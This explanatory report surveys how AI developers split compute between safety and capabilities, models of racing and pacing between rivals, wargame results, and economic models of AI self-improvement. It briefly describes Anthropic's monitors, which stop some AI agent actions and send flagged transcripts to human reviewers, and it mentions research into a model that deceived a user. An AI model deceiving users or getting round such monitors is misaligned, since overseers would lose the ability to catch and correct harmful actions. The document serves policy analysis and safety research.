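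News reports disagree about what another figure in the disclosure, 12 per cent, measures. EconoTimes takes it to be the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a more detailed account from a Chinese technology news site, takes it to be safety's share of AI-driven work. The difference matters to anyone who wants to limit AI agents, because agents used about an eighth of research compute on the first reading but could have used anything up to about half on the second. That ceiling follows because safety work used only 6 per cent of all research compute, and the 12 per cent of AI-driven compute that went to safety cannot exceed that amount.

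Anthropic expects its numbers to shift under coordinated pacing. Its examples of what a pacing agreement might involve include reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents, but it has not promised a particular share for either. Outsiders could use the published figures as a baseline for measuring a change, though the figures don't commit Anthropic to making one.

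### Does a small share mean a low priority?

Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6 per cent figure may be a poor measure of how much the company cares about safety. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this, but the point is reasonable. A researcher who spends a month working out why a model deceived a user may need only a few chips, while a colleague testing a new training method may need thousands. Counting staff or salaries might give a very different share.

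A small share of a large developer's compute can still be worth a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If only a third of that went to R&D, and safety research kept its July share of 6 per cent of R&D compute for the whole quarter, it used about $200 million of compute in three months, more than MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in a year.

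How a company classifies work that improves both safety and capabilities probably affects its safety figure more than anything else. Anthropic left this mixed work out of its safety total, so it describes its figure as conservative, but it has not published the size of the mixed category. If a company used 6 per cent of its research compute for purely safety work and another 14 per cent for mixed work, it could truthfully report either 6 per cent or 20 per cent.

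Advocates of a limit on capabilities research want to define it broadly. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that counting some harmless work as capabilities research is better than missing work that speeds up progress. They worry that companies would relabel projects to get around a limit. They admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to identify exactly which work improves capabilities. The simplest safe rule would count everything a company does, but then the company could not shift the compute it saved to safety work. Anthropic's conservative count suits their purpose fairly well, though it is a poor measure of how much useful safety work the company does.

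Anthropic's safety share also excludes the compute for its safety classifiers. The company now does a substantial amount of monitoring. One system checks what AI agents are about to do and can stop them. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. These checks use inference compute, and they use more of it as agents do more. A company could therefore double its monitoring because it had twice as many agents, without shifting its priorities towards safety.

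The figure also covers only a single week. If a large training run began that week, safety's share would fall even if the safety teams had as many chips as before. For example, if safety research uses 6 units out of 100 and a new run raises the total to 150, safety's share drops to 4 per cent. Repeated figures from one company, using the same definitions each time, would be far more informative than this first one. Comparisons between companies will stay weak until the companies agree on a method.

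Knowing whether safety researchers are refused compute they ask for would help more than knowing their share of it. A team that needs little compute and gets all of it is better off than one that has a larger share but can't run all its experiments. Anthropic's figures don't cover refusals, but former OpenAI employees have described them at that company.

### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

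In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned less than a year later, and OpenAI disbanded it.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute and got far less, through the ordinary budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to OODA Loop, a former member said the team often asked for only a fraction of its 20 per cent and was refused, which blocked its work. Leike wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over "core priorities". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026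 put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

Most of this comes from unnamed people on one side of a dispute, and some of the reports may share sources. But the reports agree on the main point, and Leike made the wider complaint about priorities under his own name. The refusals are also evidence against the objection that safety research needs less compute, since these researchers had asked for more.

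One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never made clear whether it had promised the team 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. Even 5 per cent is well above 1 to 2 per cent, if both figures are shares of the same total.

The words "secured to date" mattered more as time went on, because they tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of that year and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A fifth of the first figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of the second. (The promise may have covered more than this if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.) OpenAI could therefore have kept the generous version of the promise in full and still have been giving the team only a few per cent of its compute by the end of 2025. For such a promise to keep up with a company's growth, it would have to be a share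 of current compute, with a fixed date for checking it.

After the resignations, OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes suggests in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that there was a case for this, although critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building models may have more influence on them than a separate team would, but their compute is harder to count. Members of a separate team can compare its budget with what they were promised, while researchers spread across a large organisation mostly do the kind of mixed work that Anthropic leaves out of its safety total.

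### Researchers outside the companies

University researchers face the same problem on a much smaller budget. At $2 per chip-hour, a $1 million grant pays for 500,000 hours on an H100, or about 57 chips for a year. By Epoch's lowest figures, training GPT-4.5 took more than 86 million chip-hours. An academic group would need over 170 such grants to repeat that run, not counting the experiments that came first.

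The gap seems to influence what academics study. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic-only teams had become less common in the fields that need the most compute, especially the development of large general-purpose models. Academics were turning to models that companies had released. The timing is consistent with a shortage of compute, but companies were also hiring away researchers and holding much of the data, so compute is probably not the whole cause. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that fewer independent researchers would be able to scrutinize influential models.

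Public programmes narrow the gap a little. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot that gives researchers time on computers belonging to government agencies and companies. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. That is nearly a hundred times as many chips as the $1 million grant would rent for a year, but about 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. By Epoch's lowest figures, repeating the GPT-4.5 training run would occupy the whole machine for almost two years.

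Academics can do much with less compute, such as probing released models for hidden flaws or trying out new training methods on small ones. But they cannot easily check whether a method that works on a small model still works on a very large one, so they rely on the tests that companies choose to run and publish.

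## Game theory and simulation: how rivals respond to a limit

Developers that lose compute, or watch a competitor lose it, may change how carefully they work. No government has yet capped the compute of the leading developers, so researchers study the likely response with role-playing games and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. These methods cannot predict what a particular company will do, but they help identify the assumptions on which the case for a limit depends.

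### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

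A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same payoff but calls e the winner's advantage, which suits rivals who do not hate each other but expect the winner to take most of the gains.

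Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake a leader with safety s only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected value is s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to cut its own safety and overtake.

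If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and full enmity, the gap is 0.4, so the leader chooses safety of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 0.6. The leader's score is then 0.5, which its rival could match by dropping every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss compute, but more compute would plausibly raise a team's capability. If so, the same rule gives the effects of various limits on compute.

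| Situation | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Limit that makes the teams equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limit that halves both capabilities | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Denial aimed at the rival | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No limit, half the enmity | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

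Evenly matched teams do worst because either can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both cut precautions until none are left. Even a limit that treats both teams alike makes disaster more likely, because it narrows the gap between them without reducing the advantage a team gets from skipping precautions. Denying compute to the rival greatly reduces the risk, but halving the enmity between the teams reduces it just as much.

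More teams usually raise the risk of disaster, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are public and spread evenly between 0 and 1, with full enmity between teams, the average chance of disaster is two in three with two teams and five in six with five teams.

More surprisingly, information can raise the chance of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. The chance is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve if everything is public. A team that knows nothing has little reason to cut corners, because a small cut in safety will rarely change who wins, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind has a very good reason to do so.

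### What the worked example leaves out

The bad result for equal teams assumes that skipping safety still makes a team faster. If a rule reduced the gain from dropping every precaution from 1 point to 0.1, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. If skipping precautions gained nothing, even tied teams would have no reason to do it. A waiting period could have this effect if it lasted longer than the safety tests, because a company that skipped the tests would have its model sooner but could not use it until the period ended.

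A cap on compute does not automatically increase safety work, and could reduce it. Safety work and capability research use the same chips, so when chips are scarcer, a developer gains more in the race from each chip it moves from safety work to capability research.

Denial helps only if the leader spends its larger lead on safety. A leader at 0.9 facing a rival at 0.1 could keep its safety at 0.4 and still win easily, and the chance of disaster would stay at 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues rule this out in their model by giving teams nothing extra for finishing early. A real company earns revenue from each month it is ahead, so it might well prefer speed.

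The rival may also recover, for instance by stealing a model or finding more efficient methods. If it recovers from 0.1 to 0.5 and the leader notices, the leader's safety returns to 0.4. If the leader does not notice and keeps its safety at 0.8, the rival can win with any safety below 0.4, and the chance of disaster is then slightly higher than it would have been without the denial. American chip controls on China are the main test of how much a rival can recover.

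### A rival that is behind but can still win

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also find that a wider gap can be more dangerous than a narrow one. Their preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state's knowledge rises by chance through three levels, and at the third level it can deploy the technology without risk of disaster. Before then, it can wait or deploy the best version it can build. At the second level, it can also choose a weaker version it understands better.

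In one illustration, a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, against 1 per cent if it deploys one level below. A state at the first level will deploy immediately and run the 11 per cent risk if it desperately wants to avoid losing and its crude technology has a decent chance of winning. If it reaches the second level, it can deploy equally powerful technology at a 1 per cent risk, so its catching up makes the race safer. But when hostility is moderate or the lagging state's technology is too weak to win, that state waits, and the race is safer if the gap remains.

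This complicates the case for denying chips. An embargo that left a hostile rival slightly behind could be worse than no embargo, while one that left it no real hope of winning could be better than either. In the 2013 model, the laggard never gambles because the leader always cuts safety just enough to make gambling pointless. In this model, the laggard can move before the leader is ready, which seems more realistic for states that can deploy a weapon or an AI system whenever they choose.

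Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can raise the overall risk. In one of their examples, two states with fairly low enmity hold back from using the most powerful versions of the technology if each use carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent. If safety research brings that risk below about 17 per cent, both deploy at full power at every stage. The extra use can outweigh the improvement until the technology becomes much safer. A compute limit that allows more time for safety research may therefore help less than its supporters expect. Lower enmity, by contrast, never raises the risk in this model.

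A leader might also make a deal with its rival to avoid a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for technological leadership is high, the pact works only if the gap between the two is moderate. Chip controls that change this gap could therefore make a deal possible or rule it out.

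### Companies that divide their compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built models that include compute explicitly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models three companies that each choose what share of their compute to devote to capability research. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. In the model, danger rises with both capability and the speed of change, and safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. Each company's total compute doubles every six months.

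Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that the companies spend half their compute on capability research, and calculates what would happen under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
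|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No commercial prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that is best for the companies jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even the last rule considers only the companies' own interests. The companies go faster when they choose separately, because a company that speeds up improves its chance of winning the prize but bears only part of the danger it adds.

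Small cuts to research compute do little to slow the race in this model. If every company cut the share of its compute spent on research from 50 to 25 per cent, the race would last about 22 months instead of 18. Research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so halving a company's research compute leaves it working at about 70 per cent of its former speed, and its total compute keeps growing in the meantime.

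A company that restrains itself alone also achieves much less than a common rule would. When one company adopts the 0.06 per cent share, the others slow down only part of the way. If the cut is smaller, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

Safety requirements without a speed limit work better, but companies offset part of the benefit. If a rule made every company in the model spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, each would put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, still far higher than under a common speed rule. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

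These percentages are much less reliable than they look. Gan sets the strength of the commercial prize to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model cannot be evidence that competition causes them to race. The comparisons between policies are more useful, and they suggest that a limit must bind every competitor and be severe, at least while total compute doubles every six months.

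### Two countries and a growing stock of chips

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar model to two countries. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first it makes about 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, and there is less to absorb as it gets closer. The 81 per cent figure follows from the assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, not from measurement.

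The model allows a rough comparison between denying chips and protecting secrets:

- If export controls halved the growth of the follower's research capacity, it would need 1.3 months longer to catch up.
- If they cut the speed of its own research by a quarter, it would need 1.5 months longer. On the model's square-root rule, that takes a cut of about 44 per cent in its research compute.
- If better security halved the rate at which ideas spread, it would need 2.9 months longer.

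Security performs best, but partly because Gan assumes that borrowed ideas are important. Gan does not model what any of these measures would cost or whether a government could carry them out.

A limit on the leader alone can increase the global risk of a catastrophe. When both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 per cent in the model. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes one, but raises the global chance to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader late in the race, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the less careful follower time to reach the same level. If the leader instead pauses early for 12 months to do safety research, it uses up its whole lead, but the global chance falls to 29 per cent, close to the 27 per cent from a joint pause of the same length.

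All these results assume that the danger from both countries ends once either one finishes the race. With a joint pause of 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent under this assumption, but 79 per cent if the second country carries on until it finishes too.

Gan also finds that a joint pause becomes harder to sustain over time. Both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips, so the later a country secretly resumed research, the faster it would progress. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. Compute that accumulates unused under a limit is called a compute overhang, and it could allow a sudden jump in capability once the limit ends or someone breaks it.

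As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, it would happen after 11 months. An agreement that also slowed chip purchases should therefore last longer than one that restricted only the use of chips. These dates depend on invented values for survival, control and the cost of inspections.

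### Rivals that can watch each other

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot slow down to see whether the other will follow. Company leaders have described their own position as depending more on what rivals do. In January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

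*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which can permanently stop developing. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they race only up to a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes, because neither expects its rival to respond promptly if it stops. A firm also has less reason to stop if it thinks its rival may be the sort that never does.

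*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which the firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm has moved beyond a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. If the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, racing is stable but lasting joint restraint is not. If the risk is high, the reverse is true. In between, either can last, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other.

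Under the pacing strategy, tied firms pause together unless they are already too far above the threshold, whereas in the 2013 model a tie guarantees disaster. A pacing firm with a lead uses part of it to advance to a chosen distance above the threshold, then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because firms that can hide new capabilities for a while can each build a larger lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps firms hold back. The findings differ largely because the later models let firms react to what they see. Frontier developers constantly watch each other's releases and adjust their plans, so the later models fit them better in this respect. If so, reporting rules for compute could help even without a cap,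 though they would help less if the companies think the risk is low.

*Racing to Ruin* argues that faster detection can at first make things worse at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that falls behind can also attack its rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will do this rather than accept a large disadvantage in AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

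If one state is close to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, its rival has reason to disable the project. The rival's survival is in danger if the state loses control of the system, and it faces an opponent with overwhelming power if the state keeps control. If each side knows this, a bid for dominance will probably fail, so neither should attempt one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

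*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such attacks might escalate. A state could begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a model, and in extreme cases could destroy data centres or the chip supply chain. Precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War.

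These precedents support the claim that states sabotage dangerous projects, but they provide little evidence about whether the threat of sabotage keeps the peace between equals. The attackers were already at war with Germany. Neither Iran nor North Korea could retaliate in kind, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite attempts to sabotage its program.

Deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is doing and be able to stop it. Even a state that has found its rival's data centre may not know what the chips are being used for. Progress may be gradual, with no obvious moment at which an attack becomes justified. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

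Developers can protect themselves too, by improving their cybersecurity or spreading their work across many sites. If these measures ruled out cyberattacks, the rival could threaten only a physical attack, which could start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a government crash programme to build superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation.

The argument implies that chip denial could encourage sabotage. In the worked example, cutting the rival's capability to 0.1 made the leader much safer but also left the rival with little to lose from sabotage. If the rival then reduced the leader's capability to 0.1 as well, the teams would be level again and safety would fall to zero. Sabotage reduces the danger only if the threat of it restrains both sides or if the attacks stop both projects.

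### What happens when people play

People in a race may not calculate as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a test in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. The unsafe option gave faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Participants' early habits, their opponents' choices and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe play, beyond their general attitude to risk. The effect of falling behind fits the idea of a frustrated laggard. However, participants risked only their own rewards, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm people who had no part in the race.

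Longer role-playing games allow players to negotiate, deceive and attack. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, typically the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn, a team took up to two actions of its own invention and divided its research capacity among AI projects, in secret if it wished. A facilitator decided the results, often by rolling dice.

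In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when they did, somebody usually cheated. Players representing companies talked to governments a great deal about safety but often neglected it in their own research. Some games went better, usually because governments cooperated or players paused development before reaching the most advanced systems. But no team that had such a system delayed deploying it over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

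Compute became a source of conflict in most games. In about a third of the more recent ones, it was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's chip factories, which set American companies back considerably. Disrupting the chip supply generally slowed AI development without stopping it, and made governments less willing to trust each other.

Such games are good at revealing moves that a simple model omits, but they don't reliably show how likely those moves are. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the review. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked on AI or AI policy or were training to do so. Most in-person groups were in Britain or the United States and none was in China, so the behaviour of the "Chinese government" mostly reflects how Western players imagine it.

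The rules may also have encouraged some of the results. After an agreement, for example, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it wanted to cheat, which probably gave some players the idea. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not compare games with and without a compute limit, so their review cannot show what a limit would have changed. The players' failure to delay deployment is harder to attribute to the rules, since the facilitator openly offered them a safer choice and most of them knew about the risks. Still, a disaster in the game had no consequences for them beyond a bad ending.

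## Economic models: whether compute limits AI self-improvement

Gan's models of rival developers assume that research speed rises with the square root of compute. That assumption matters more once AI systems do much of the research. If AI agents let a company do ten times as much research work with the same supply of chips for experiments, progress might become several times faster, because better ideas would make better use of the chips. Or it might barely speed up, because most of the new ideas would have to wait until chips were free to test them. A limit on research compute would do little to slow self-improving AI in the first case, but would slow it greatly in the second.

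### A formula for researchers and chips

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a production function. Most of this debate uses one with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the pace of progress, L is research labour, and K is research compute. Each is a multiple of its present level, so all three start at 1. Labour includes work that AI does in place of human researchers. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters at the starting point. If a is 0.55, 1 per cent more labour raises the pace by about 0.55 per cent, and 1 per cent more compute raises it by about 0.45 per cent. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other, and ρ (rho) restates σ in a form that is easier to calculate with. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = L^a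 × K^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

Labour and compute are complements if the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, and substitutes if it is above 1. Left and right shoes are perfect complements (σ = 0), because extra left shoes make no more pairs. Butter and margarine are substitutes. Labour and compute would be substitutes if a very good researcher could learn from a few small experiments what an average one learns from many large ones. They would be complements if every idea, however good, needed a large experiment to test it.

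Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, cites a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. The table uses these weights.

| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a quarter of the compute | Labour needed to make up for that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.43 | No amount is enough |
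| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 0.54 | 3.1 times |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35.4 | 0.60 | 2.0 times |

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so ten times the labour raises the pace of progress to 1 ÷ (0.55/10 + 0.45), or about 2.0 times today's. More labour can only shrink the first term in the brackets towards zero, so the pace can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2 times today's. There is no such ceiling at σ = 1 or above, but Kwa calculates that at σ = 1 researchers must still become about 3.5 times as productive before overall progress doubles.

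The same formula gives the effect of a cut in compute. At σ = 1, a company left with a quarter of its research compute keeps 0.25^0.45, or about 54 per cent, of its former pace, close to the 50 per cent given by Gan's square-root rule. The figure is 43 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 60 per cent at σ = 2, so the elasticity seems to make little difference here. It makes a large difference once AI labour is plentiful. If a company had already multiplied its labour by ten, the same cut would leave it with 27 per cent of its pre-cut pace at σ = 0.5 and 80 per cent at σ = 2.

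### Four companies and two opposite answers

Nobody can observe σ directly, but companies' spending provides some evidence about it. Over the past decade, computing power became much cheaper while AI researchers became more expensive. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have started using far more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

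The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is 2.58. This means that when researchers became 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per researcher. On this estimate, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop automated research from speeding up.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so useful tests may have to grow along with the models. This version gives a σ of −0.10. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and large experiments perfect complements.

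The two versions differ because the first measures the price of an operation on a chip, while the second measures the price of a test at a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run. Suppose an operation falls to a tenth of its old price while the largest run grows a hundredfold. A test at 1 per cent of the size of the largest run then becomes ten times more expensive. Meanwhile, companies spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. In the first version, they are spending more on an input that became cheaper, as buyers do when it can replace something else. In the second, they are spending more on it even though its price rose, as buyers do when they cannot manage without it.

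Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two models. The baseline has somewhat better data. But if it were the right model, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have barely changed the estimate, and the estimate collapsed. Most of their checks, such as dropping 2024 or using only DeepMind's data, change little, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89. They regard that as a similar result, but an estimate below 1 implies a limit to what more labour can achieve.

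The data on research compute are especially limited. Companies had not published how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true proportion was different but steady, the estimates would still hold. If it changed much, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be "badly wrong", because the assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

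Even perfect records from these years would be weak evidence about automated research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research in their sample. Their σ therefore describes how companies substituted between human researchers and chips when both were expensive, and we can infer little from it about AI researchers that might outnumber humans a hundred to one and think faster. Wages, staff numbers and training runs also mostly rose together for a decade, which makes their effects hard to separate. Finally, the method assumes that companies bought the cheapest mix of staff and chips for their research, which would not hold for a company that bought chips to impress investors or to keep chips from a rival.

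### Why plentiful labour may not be enough

AI research could slow down even with no shortage of chips, because ideas get harder to find. Researchers have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, and each further improvement takes more work than the last.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, defines the return to research, r, as the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for research problems getting harder, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, they do not, and progress slows.

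For example, suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and that no work is duplicated. With r at 2, the next two doublings take 8.5 and 6 months. With r at 1, every doubling takes 12 months. With r at 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months, so progress keeps slowing even though AI has replaced every human researcher.

This example ignores the need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu work out what happens when it is included:

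- If labour and compute are substitutes, progress runs away when r is above 1.
- At σ = 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so r × 0.55 must be above 1, which means an r of more than about 1.8.
- If they are complements, progress runs away only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI's help.

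*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r and adds a new one. The last column below shows each central estimate multiplied by 0.55, which is what remains if σ is 1.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range | r × 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.46 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.66 |
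| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.69 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.04 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.59 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, which is enough for runaway progress if chips are no obstacle. When compute's weight is included, only one is still above 1, by a small margin. The studies measured research effort in different ways, so the last column is a rough guide, but it suggests that whether compute limits self-improvement depends at least as much on r as on σ.

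Tadepalli also points out that simple models assume enough weak researchers can replace one brilliant researcher. The new model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does per chip on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

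Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes in half of its attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling removes about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs a human. After allowing for the part of this trend that came from bigger training runs, the return on capability is 3.45, well above the 1 it needs. The return on efficiency, the last figure in the table, is 1.07. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the simulations ended in an explosion, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. The share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 per cent among the fifth with the fastest, so most of the uncertainty is about how quickly AI is becoming more efficient to run. The model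 leaves out compute for experiments, so the simulations cannot show whether a shortage of it would prevent an explosion.

### How strong the feedback is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, ask whether AI self-improvement is already strong enough to keep itself going. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human staff, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. This is different from full automation, because progress could still slow down even if AI took over all the research.

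Their test is whether the product of three numbers is above 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs were both roughly tripling each year. The second is the extra research effort a company gets from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third is how many points models gain on that index as algorithms improve, which is about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency. For the product to exceed 1, the second number must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

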